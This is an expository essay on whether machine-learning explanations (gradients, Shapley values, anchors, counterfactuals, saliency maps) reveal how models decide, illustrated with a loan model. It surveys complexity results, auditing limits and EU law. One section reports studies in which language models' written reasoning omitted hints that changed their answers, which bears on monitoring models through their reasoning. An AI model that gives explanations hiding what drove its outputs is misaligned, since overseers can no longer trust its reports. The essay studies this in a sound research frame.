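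All these results assume that every combination of feature values is possible. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied explanations that consider only realistic inputs. In their example, a tree distinguishes pictures of the digits 0 and 1. A few pixels may be enough to identify every genuine 0, but not if the remaining pixels could form part of a cat. A second model that recognises realistic inputs can exclude pictures of cats, but then the explanation has to take account of both models. If the second model is a neural network, the minimum-change query for a tree goes from polynomial to NP-complete. For a linear classifier, the query becomes NP-complete even if the second model is also linear. The most tractable explanations in the original table may therefore be ones that take impossible applicants into account.

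### What the results assume

An NP-complete problem is intractable only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution. If P equaled NP, every entry in the first three rows of the original table would become polynomial. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in November 2026, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity.

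In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes exponential time. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm's running time for n variables is about 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), up to constants in the exponent. This grows more slowly than any exponential 2ᶜⁿ but faster than any polynomial, so it doesn't affect the NP-complete entries.

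The 2020 comparison of shallow and deep neural networks, the result most likely to be in danger, rests on the same assumption as it did before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. The ordinary complexity classes couldn't separate these networks, because networks with only a few layers are already hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterized complexity, which examines how difficulty depends on one particular quantity, here the number of answers that may change. They proved that for the minimum-change query, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36, if the numbers in the networks have few digits. The proof assumes that each level in a series of problem classes, the W(Maj)-hierarchy, is strictly harder than the one below. It doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the refutation doesn't show that any of these levels coincide.

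The work on ensembles is slightly more vulnerable to the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It assumes that no method for finding k mutually connected points in a network (the clique problem) can confine the effect of k to a separate factor in the running time, and uses this to show the same for the number of trees. ETH implied this assumption, which has therefore lost one of its supports, though nobody has refuted it. There is no practical effect for now, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the claim is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

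### Objections to the measure

One objection is that complexity measures a computer's effort rather than a person's understanding. Replacing the feature names with codes, as in the auditor's linear model, doesn't change the complexity results, but people without the list of names can no longer understand the explanations. An explanation can also be too long to follow. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model with a thousand features, but that reason might contain 400 of them. Barceló and colleagues reply that they don't claim to have found the right definition and are studying how far a formal notion agrees with folk wisdom about a subjective one. This is a fair defence of their theorems, but it means that low complexity can't establish that people understand a model's decisions. High complexity is more informative, since neither people nor software can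 give an applicant an explanation they can't compute.

The complexity results concern worst cases. An NP-complete result means that some networks become hard to explain as they grow, but a particular network may be easy. A network with three binary inputs, for example, has only eight cases to check. Perceptrons are networks without hidden layers, so the class of neural networks includes every linear model as well as the intractable cases. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation and call for analyses that identify what makes models hard to explain in practice. The mᵏ result for ensembles is a good example because it depends on the number of trees and endpoints, which a developer can look up. But a borrower who asks whether her lender's model is interpretable still gets an answer about that type of model rather than the particular model used to refuse her a loan.

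The ranking also changes with the query, as Barceló and colleagues concede. They describe finding a definition that doesn't depend on particular queries as a challenge for future research. Amir and colleagues partly address this by proving some of their results for a broad family of queries at once. But the dependence isn't clearly a defect. An applicant who wants to reapply needs the minimum change, which is easy to compute for both trees and linear models. An auditor may instead want to know what share of applicants without a guarantor the lender approves. That requires counting completions, which is a good reason to prefer a tree.

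## What explanations of single decisions reveal about the rest of the model

Suppose a second lender approves applicants who have a guarantor and refuses everyone else. Its score is G, so for the applicant with a debt, no steady income and no guarantor, the gradient is (0, 0, 1) and the nearest counterfactual is to add a guarantor. The original loan model gives her the same gradient and counterfactual. But the first lender approves an applicant with a steady income, no debt and no guarantor, while the second refuses that applicant. The applicant with the debt could not tell from either explanation which lender had refused her.

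Some explanations would let her tell the two models apart. Her Shapley values are (0, 0, −1/2) under the second model and (−1/12, −1/12, −11/24) under the original. With only three yes/no features, we can measure how much she learns from each method by counting possible models. There are 256 ways to approve or refuse the eight kinds of applicant, and 128 of them refuse her.

| What she knows besides the refusal | Models still possible |
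|---|---|
| nothing | 128 |
| a guarantor would have been enough | 64 |
| the gradient is (0, 0, 1) | 16 |
| the full list of sufficient reasons | 8 |
| the Shapley values against the average applicant | 1 |

The counterfactual determines one more row of the loan table. The gradient determines three, because each of its numbers is the change in score from switching one answer. The three Shapley values depend on all eight scores, and only the original model produces those three values.

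The count for the Shapley values assumes she knows that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common and that every score is 0 or 1. The count for the gradient assumes she knows that the formula contains no squared terms, which can change the gradient without changing any decision. If the formula might contain them, all 128 models would still be possible.

### What makes an explanation informative

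Günther and colleagues turned this kind of counting into a general definition. It starts with a class F, which contains every function that the decision function f might be, given what the recipient already knows. The prediction for an input x₀ narrows this down to

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)},

and the explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation would be correct. In the loan example, F_predict has 128 members and F_explain has 64, 16, 8 or 1.

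An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function the model could be, which is a weak requirement when the class of possible functions is infinite. For example, a decision tree on continuous features has a flat score except where it makes a cut, so its gradient is almost always zero. From a zero gradient, an applicant who earns exactly £21,350 can conclude that the tree has no cut at exactly £21,350. This excludes some trees, but a tree with a cut a fraction of a penny away is still possible and would treat practically everyone the same way as an excluded one.

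The definition of "informative" is therefore stricter. It compares the lists of outputs that the functions in F_predict and F_explain could give to n other inputs drawn at random. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, F_explain can produce fewer lists than F_predict. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, both classes can produce the same lists. In that case, however many other applicants the recipient asks about, every combination of answers that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

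An explanation passes the test if it restricts the model in even a tiny region, as long as some inputs fall there. Passing may therefore mean very little, but an explanation that fails such a lenient test has a serious problem. An earlier version of the paper measured information by how well a class can fit random labels. The November 2026 version uses the lists of outputs instead, which are easier to interpret and make the negative results stronger.

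### Straight lines and small bumps

Gradients are informative for linear functions because the gradient and prediction for a single input determine the whole function. A linear function has the form w·x + b. The gradient is w, and the prediction then fixes b. Suppose an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 10, in thousands of pounds, is told that her score is −0.4 and the gradient is (0.03, −0.05). Then b is −0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.5, and she knows the whole model. She can then calculate that someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 5 would score 0.75.

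Now suppose she knows only that the score is a differentiable function, which roughly means a smooth one. Let g be any such function that gives her the same score as f, and let x₁, …, xₙ be other applicants. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative by building a hybrid of f and g:

1. Draw a ball around x₀ that is small enough to contain none of the other applicants. With continuous features this is possible with probability 1, because nobody in a random sample matches her exactly.
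2. Let the hybrid equal f in the inner half of the ball and g outside the ball, and join the two smoothly in between.
3. The hybrid has f's score and gradient at x₀, so it belongs to F_explain. It also gives every other applicant the score that g gives them.

Since g could be any function with the right score at x₀, the gradient excludes no list of scores for the other applicants.

The hybrid need not be very steep, so the theorem still holds for functions of limited steepness, and even for functions that stay within a tiny distance of a straight line. Adding small ripples to a function can change its gradient at a point while hardly affecting the scores. For example, sin(1000x)/1000 has a slope of 1 at zero but never rises above 0.001. Limiting how fast the gradient can change restores information, because the gradient at x₀ then constrains the scores nearby. For polynomials, a limit on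 the degree and the coefficients has the same effect.

### The results for the other methods

The same pattern recurs for Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even of limited steepness | functions whose gradient changes at a limited rate |
| Shapley values | trees of any depth, and additive models built from them | trees of limited depth |
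| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | trees of any depth, continuous or differentiable functions | trees of limited depth, or functions of limited steepness if the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth, continuous or differentiable functions |

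The Shapley result is surprising because these values depend on far more of the model than a gradient does. The theorem covers the common version, in which unknown features vary as they do in the population. The values for x₀ then depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost surely contains no such inputs. A deep enough tree can put each sampled applicant in a tiny box of their own, give each box any score, and offset the effect on the average elsewhere. A tree of depth K can do this only up to a point, because it has at most 2ᴷ endpoints. Once the sampled applicants occupy all of them, the tree's average output can no longer vary freely.

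For additive models, Shapley values do exactly what their users hope. The value for feature j is

φⱼ(x) = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ,

where gⱼ is the model's own curve for that feature. If an applicant's income of £21,350 gets −0.3, then the income curve really does stand 0.3 below its average at £21,350. But if each curve is a tree of unlimited depth, it could stand 0.3 above its average at £21,400. The values are correct, they match the model's real components, and they still give the applicant no information about anyone else. The biologist who reads all ten curves of a small additive model knows what it does with every sequence, whereas someone who receives the ten Shapley values for one sequence knows a single point on each curve, up to a constant. Decomposability and the explanation of single decisions come apart here even for the kind of model that suits both best.

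How much an anchor or counterfactual reveals about the rest of the model depends mainly on whether it guarantees the decision for a whole region. An anchor with no exceptions guarantees that everyone it covers gets the same decision. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that every input closer to x₀ gets the original decision. If a program finds a counterfactual without proving it is the nearest, it establishes the decision for that one point only. According to Günther and colleagues, all practical tools work this way because they rely on search heuristics. Finding the smallest change to any single feature doesn't help either, because the guarantee covers only a few lines through x₀, which a random sample misses.

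### Adding the missing guarantee

A lender can keep a complex model and still make its explanations informative by publishing how far each one holds. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) had already argued for this on other grounds. It compared local explanations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. Engineers can use Newtonian physics safely because they know where it fails. People who receive a local explanation usually don't know where it fails, and the explanation is no evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy.

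*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) imagines a loan applicant aged 32, with an income of $50,000 and a bank balance of $4,000, who learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earning slightly more. She may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice. Even a correct counterfactual guarantees none of this, and she has no way to check her assumptions.

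The proposed card lists which of these assumptions are safe. In an example based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as he does not open a checking account, and his housing and other credits make no difference. According to the card, a change in his job or number of dependants might alter the decision, and the same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

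For the loan model, a card could state that the lender approves everyone with a guarantor, whatever their income and debts. The refused applicant would then know that if she reapplied with a guarantor, she would be approved even if she had lost her job or taken on more debt. Together with the refusal, this leaves 8 of the 128 models, compared with 64 for the counterfactual alone. But the lender can make this promise only after checking all applicants with a guarantor, so the information comes from examining the model well beyond her own case.

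### Combining many explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting thousands and looking for patterns, as analysts often do, doesn't avoid the problem. For anchors with exceptions, this holds as long as the anchors don't overlap. The construction is the same as for one explanation, but with a small bump around every explained input. It works because a rich class still contains models that treat the other inputs in any way at all.

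The most common way to combine explanations is to average the absolute Shapley values of each feature over a dataset. Scientists then discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found examples of this practice in biology, medicine and several other fields, and proved that it can remove features the model's output clearly depends on. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring, and one such feature has a Shapley value of exactly zero at every point of the ring.

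A small table shows how this can happen. A lender records each applicant's district and work sector. Only the eight combinations in bold occur, and they are equally common.

| Score | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 | Sector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | **+1** | **+1** | −3 | −3 |
| District B | −3 | −3 | **+1** | **+1** |
| District C | +3 | **−1** | **−1** | +3 |
| District D | **−1** | +3 | +3 | **−1** |

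Among real applicants, the score depends only on the district. It is +1 in A and B, and −1 in C and D. An applicant from district A in sector 1 therefore scores +1, while the average score is 0. If we learn her district first, the expected score falls to −1, the average of the first row, so the district gets −1. If we learn her sector first, the expected score stays at 0, and learning the district then raises it to +1, so the district gets +1. The district's Shapley value is the average of the two, which is 0, and the sector's is +1. The same happens, with the signs reversed where necessary, for all eight kinds of real applicant. An analyst who relied on these values would keep the sector and discard the district, the only feature that affects real applicants' scores.

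The calculation goes wrong because it uses scores for combinations that never occur, and a model can have any scores there. To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the values, so that every combination can occur. In the example, this raises the district's average absolute value from 0 to 1. They prove that if a feature's values are exactly zero throughout the shuffled population, the model's output there does not depend on that feature. If the average absolute value is at most ε and scores lie between 0 and 1, some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than d²ε, where d is the number of features.

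With ten features and an average of 0.0001, that bound is 0.01, or a typical error of up to 0.1 in the score. With a hundred features and an average of 0.001, it is 10, which is too large to be useful because scores can differ by at most 1. The bound also applies to the shuffled population, in which real combinations of feature values may be rare. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular program for approximating these values, with an extra term for sampling error.

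This theorem is consistent with the one about finite numbers of explanations because it concerns an average over a whole population, and that average changes little however the model behaves on a few inputs. Averaged Shapley values can therefore justify dropping a column from a dataset, but an applicant can't use them to predict her own result.

*ExplainReduce* (2025) starts from a large set of local surrogates and, instead of averaging them, searches for a small subset that together approximates the model. It measures success partly by coverage, the share of the data that at least one chosen surrogate explains well enough. Coverage alone can mislead. The rules "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone" together match every decision a lender makes, but a new applicant also needs to know which rule applies to her.

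*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters explanations of many decisions. It was motivated by Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. For each image, the method computes a heatmap of how much every pixel contributed to the classification. It then reduces the heatmaps to a coarser grid and groups similar ones, and each group may represent a distinct strategy. In recordings of a program playing the video games Breakout and Video Pinball, the groups matched important phases of play that were harder to find in the game images themselves. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added a score for how clearly the groups separate, which can help an analyst find the classes most likely to involve an artefact.

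Delzer and Bender (2026) recount in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that work of this kind exposed an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Other researchers found a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital's X-rays. When Delzer and Bender themselves used SpRAy to sort images into groups, it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

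These successes are compatible with the theorems, which concern tables of features rather than images. A heatmap that highlights a copyright tag gives an analyst good reason to remove the tag and run the classifier again, and the new output shows whether the tag affected the classification of that image. An analyst can find a fault this way from a single heatmap, but showing that the classifier has no such faults would require knowing about the images whose heatmaps nobody computed, because a rare artefact might affect only those.

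### Attributions that do no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested whether additive attributions help answer a specific question, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower this applicant's score. This is a narrower test than asking whether an explanation reveals anything at all.

Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and an average or baseline output. It is linear if, for an additive model, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's own curve. Shapley values have both properties, as does integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem also assumes continuous features and a class of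 models rich enough to include some simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

When a model has only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the score minus the average score. If that feature is income, and an applicant scores 0.7 when the average is 0.5, her income gets an attribution of +0.2. This is true whether a little more income would raise or lower her score, because neither number depends on the slope at her income. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, with any number of features, the class contains a model for every combination of attribution value and behaviour near the input.

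They express the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between "rises" and "falls". Let the sensitivity be the worst-case probability of detecting a fall when there is one, and the specificity the worst-case probability of correctly reporting a rise. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no use of the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

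Worst cases might be rare, so the researchers also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under certain baselines. They then trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, recorded the network's output, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted how it changed. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

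The objection that trained models are much simpler than the strange functions in the proofs seems partly right for gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues themselves suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often quite simple. The objection does not hold for Shapley values on this question, because the networks behind this evidence had learned from real data in the ordinary way. Simplicity is also not always enough, since *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed.

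Running a model on a slightly different input is a more reliable way to find out how it handles that input than relying on an explanation of one decision. Suppose a model's steepness is known not to exceed 1, and an engineer wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. Five random trials have about a 92% chance of detecting such a feature. Testing ten features together takes an estimated 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%. An engineer can easily run that many, but an applicant who has only a letter from the lender can't run any.

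### Certainty and probability

All the negative theorems of Günther and colleagues concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. This standard is demanding and gives an odd result for anchors. Suppose that, according to an anchor, the lender refuses 95% of applicants with an income under £20,000 and no guarantor. If we pick a hundred such applicants at random, we should expect about 95 refusals, and the probability that the lender approves all hundred is 0.05¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10¹³⁰. Under the theorem, the anchor still counts as uninformative for deep trees because a hundred approvals remain possible. By any ordinary standard, the anchor is very informative about the group, even though it doesn't guarantee the decision for any particular member.

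The paper acknowledges the gap and leaves arguments from high probability to future research. Such arguments won't help every method equally. An anchor's precision is a probability, so it supports predictions directly. Because a gradient isn't a probability, the recipient needs to know which functions training tends to produce, which is again knowledge about the model as a whole, to conclude that nearby applicants will probably get similar scores.

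The assumption of continuous features also matters. If every feature has a limited number of values, a counterfactual is a case that could turn up in a sample, so learning its decision is informative by definition. This is why the bare counterfactual could eliminate half of the 128 loan models. The exception matters less for larger tables. One with income to the nearest pound and ten other columns has so many possible rows that learning the decision for one of them makes little difference.

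Local explanations can still be correct and useful. Günther and colleagues accept them as heuristics for exploring data and finding faults in code, where an analyst can test each suggestion. The researchers are concerned about high-stakes decisions, where the recipient can't test the explanation and is likely to generalise from it.

### Does a useful explanation require a simple model?

The theorems are meant to support the conjecture that only simple decision functions have useful local explanations for every input. The paper proves something slightly different, because its results concern classes of functions, and therefore what the recipient knows about the model, rather than the complexity of the function itself. Even if a lender used a linear model, the gradient would be uninformative to an applicant who thought the model could be any function. The nearest counterfactual is informative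 for trees of any depth, which seems to refute the conjecture if "useful" means only "informative".

A useful explanation probably has to do more than identify the nearest counterfactual. If a lender's model switches between approval and refusal with every few pounds of income, the counterfactual nearest to a refused applicant will be very close to her, and she will learn only that the lender refuses people who earn within £3 of her salary. The more erratic the decisions around her, the smaller the region the explanation covers. In this sense the conjecture is convincing: for every input to have a useful explanation, every input must lie in a reasonably large region where the model behaves predictably.

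But a model can meet that condition without being simple enough to understand as a whole. The balanced tree with 10,000 nodes is too big to grasp, yet the path to each of its 5,000 endpoints is an anchor without exceptions. If a million applicants are spread evenly over the endpoints, each path correctly predicts the decisions for 200 of them. Every applicant can have a short and informative explanation. The conjecture holds for such a tree only if "simple" means predictable around each input, rather than short to describe.

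This favors the per-decision definition, because explaining every decision is still less demanding than understanding the whole model. But the definition can't be only about single decisions. The path through the tree is informative because the applicant knows that it comes from a tree and that everyone who follows it gets the same result. If the lender had sent her the same conditions as a description of her case alone, she would have learned nothing reliable about the other 199.

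A lender's decisions might be predictable for most applicants but erratic for those near the borderline, who are most likely to ask for an explanation. A lender that reports what share of its decisions have a useful explanation should therefore also report which applicants don't get one.

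## Whether an explanation is true of the model, and who can check it

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. "Because of your debt" would be a plausible reason for the applicant's refusal, but it is false of the loan model. LIME's explanation that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" was faithful, but a reader judging by plausibility would have preferred a religious word.

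Researchers themselves have sometimes relied on plausibility. Demichelis points out that the LIME and SHAP papers both used human judgment to evaluate their explanations, and that the SHAP paper appealed to "human intuition". People can judge whether they understand an explanation, but they cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is true of the model. Theorems by Günther and colleagues show that even a faithful explanation may reveal nothing about how the model handles other inputs.

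### Randomising the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested faithfulness by destroying what a network had learned. It replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the new saliency map with the original after each step. For Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, this took 17 steps. If a map describes what the network learned, it should change a great deal over these steps.

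In a second test, they trained a new network on the same images with the labels shuffled. Such a network can still reach more than 95% accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but it does no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, also failed.

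Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The maps looked much the same, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps. But the signs were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for a class often counted against it. The rank correlation with the original map, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The outline remains because integrated gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's value by a gradient. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels have the value 0, so their product is also 0, and the digit stands out even if the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. People expect a bird classifier to use the bird's edges, so they can easily mistake such a map for an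 explanation.

Later work has adopted the weight test as a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of an image classifier called HiT and found low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. This shows only that the maps depend on the weights. The paper takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which goes too far, because a method that computed the correct map and then turned it upside down would also pass the test.

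Explanations of classifiers trained on tabular data have a similar problem. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same type of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a doctor who saw only the explanations would struggle to say which classifier had learned anything about cancer.

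### Removing features and planting causes

Another test changes the input but not the model. If an explanation names certain features as important, removing them should change the score more than removing others. The tester first has to decide what removing a feature means. For the loan application, suppose the tester replaces one of the applicant's answers with every possible answer in turn and averages the scores. The applicant's original score is 0.

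| Answers replaced | Average score |
|---|---|
| guarantor | 1/2 |
| income | 0 |
| debt | 0 |
| income and debt | 1/4 |

Income and debt seem irrelevant when tested one at a time, which makes an explanation that gives them any weight look unfaithful. Testing them together shows that they matter. The applicant's Shapley values assign part of the refusal to each, so they would fail the first version of the test and do better in the second, even though the model and the values are the same in both.

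Removing part of an image can also give a misleading result. An X-ray with a grey square over part of it is unlike anything in the training data, so if the score drops, the cause may be the unfamiliar square rather than the loss of what it covers.

A tester can check an explanation against a known answer by building that answer into the model. For example, a developer could train a classifier on photographs in which a small mark determines the label, then move the mark between images to confirm that the classifier relies on it. A faithful explanation should identify the mark. The loan model allows the same check in principle, because its rule is known in advance. Tests that alter components inside a network also compare an explanation with the effect of a deliberate change.

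Planted causes are usually much simpler than the patterns a model learns from data, so a method that finds a planted cause may still miss subtler ones. The test can also fail a method that is designed to measure something else. If a tester planted the guarantor as the only cause, and conditional Shapley values also gave weight to a duplicate column that the model ignores, the tester would count that as an error, even though those values are meant to do so.

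Bordt and colleagues conclude that tests can rule out unreasonable methods but cannot show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. This argument is convincing for measures of importance but less convincing for counterfactuals, because anyone who can run the model can check them quickly.

### When a language model explains itself

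A language model can classify a loan application and then write an explanation of the label. It generates the explanation as it does any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation that produced the label. Its training data contain many human accounts of why banks refuse loans, so it can give plausible reasons whether or not they affected the classification.

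Researchers can test a model's written explanations by introducing an influence they control. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. Their explanations gave reasons for A based on the question's content and almost never mentioned the pattern.

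Chen, Benton and colleagues used a similar design for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. They counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, so the hint had very probably caused the switch. Then they checked whether the model's reasoning before its answer acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not hold today.

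In the same experiment, though, both models acknowledged hints more often than earlier models that did not write out long reasoning. Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR reported a more favourable result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. METR used clues too complicated for a model to exploit without working through them in writing, and the written reasoning almost always showed when the model had used the clue.

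The two results are consistent, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing about it but has to write out the steps of a calculation if it needs the text to carry them out. Many classifications are closer to the first case. A language model can probably refuse a loan without any written working, and an explanation requested afterwards plays no part in the decision. The researchers chose to test influences that a model might well leave out, so the 25% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of everyday explanations are false. An explanation can also be true but incomplete, like a sufficient reason that omits the applicant's ethnicity.

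The best way to check a single written explanation is the same as for a counterfactual. If the model's paragraph gives the lack of a guarantor as the reason, a tester can add a guarantor to the application and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

### One reason from an interested party

All of these tests require access to the model, which the applicant doesn't have. She also depends on a lender whose interests differ from hers. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, where the provider of an explanation knows the recipient might use it against them. In an adversarial setting, the provider can make explanations look harmless even when the decisions behind them are not.

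*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the applicant to someone a bouncer turns away from a club. Because it is illegal to refuse people for their skin colour, a bouncer who does so will give them another reason that they are likely to accept.

Someone turned away by a bouncer who says he objects to her shoes can check whether she is wearing the shoes he describes, and whether his reason fits a refusal rather than an admission. She cannot check whether he turns away everyone with such shoes, as a real explanation would imply, because she has seen only one case. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the same holds for a classifier behind a website. Whatever the true grounds of a decision, some rule that uses only legitimate features would have led to it too, so a single decision and its explanation cannot show which rule was used.

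Associations that investigate clubs get around this by sending several people who differ only in the suspected feature. Conflicting decisions are evidence of discrimination. With a classifier, a false explanation must also conflict with the model's decision on some other input, so repeated requests could in principle expose it. But Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer is unlikely to find such a conflict in practical settings, including a neural network trained on German credit data.

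### How many cases an auditor needs

Applicants could pool their letters, or an outside organisation could collect them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024), the auditor receives n randomly drawn cases, each with its decision and explanation, and nothing else. The paper treats a local explanation as a pair: a region R around the input x, and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f within that region. The local loss is the probability of a mismatch,

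L(x) = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in R ).

If all eight kinds of applicant in the loan model are equally common, the explanation "We refuse everyone who has a debt and no guarantor" covers a quarter of applicants and has a local loss of 0. "We refuse everyone without a guarantor" covers half of applicants and has a local loss of 1/4, because the model approves the quarter of them who have a steady income and no debt. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, say 0.1, and tries to estimate what share of all explanations have a loss of at least γ.

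Whether this is feasible depends on how many people the regions cover. Let λ be the smallest share of the population that any explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ. With fewer, any auditing method will have some classifier and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong with probability at least one third. This is because the auditor has to see other people in a region to check a rule about it. If an explanation covers one applicant in ten million, a collection of 100,000 cases will probably contain nobody else it applies to.

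The proof shows that an auditor cannot make up for having few cases per region by combining evidence from thousands of regions. It constructs classifiers for which a handful of cases per region carries no information about how good the explanations are. The paper also gives a method that works when regions are large. It splits the cases in two and checks the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other.

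The region an explanation covers tends to shrink as the number of features grows. The paper's example places the data on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a linear rule inside a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum is less than one billionth of the population.

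These limits apply to one kind of auditor, which could still audit a lender that has a few columns of data and explains its decisions with broad anchors. The framework doesn't cover Shapley values, which specify neither a region nor a rule. A successful audit also wouldn't show whether the explanations misled people in some other way. Even so, the result is discouraging for collectives of applicants. The method by Zhong and colleagues keeps explanations faithful, but the narrow ones they designed to protect lenders' models would be among the hardest to check.

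Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no solution except an auditor with more access to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an auditor no longer needs the explanations. If she can submit any input and see the decision, she can compare applicants who differ only in ethnicity, or measure approval rates on a dataset she chooses. They say she would do better to ignore explanations from a company with no interest in revealing a problem. They are right about explanations the company selects, but an auditor may still find it useful to generate her own. Analysts who did this found that a copyright tag was helping a classifier to recognise horses.

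### What European law requires

The most detailed judicial statement on these explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this inadequate, and a second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the company must disclose.

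The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision even if another company makes the final choice, as long as that company "draws strongly" on the score.

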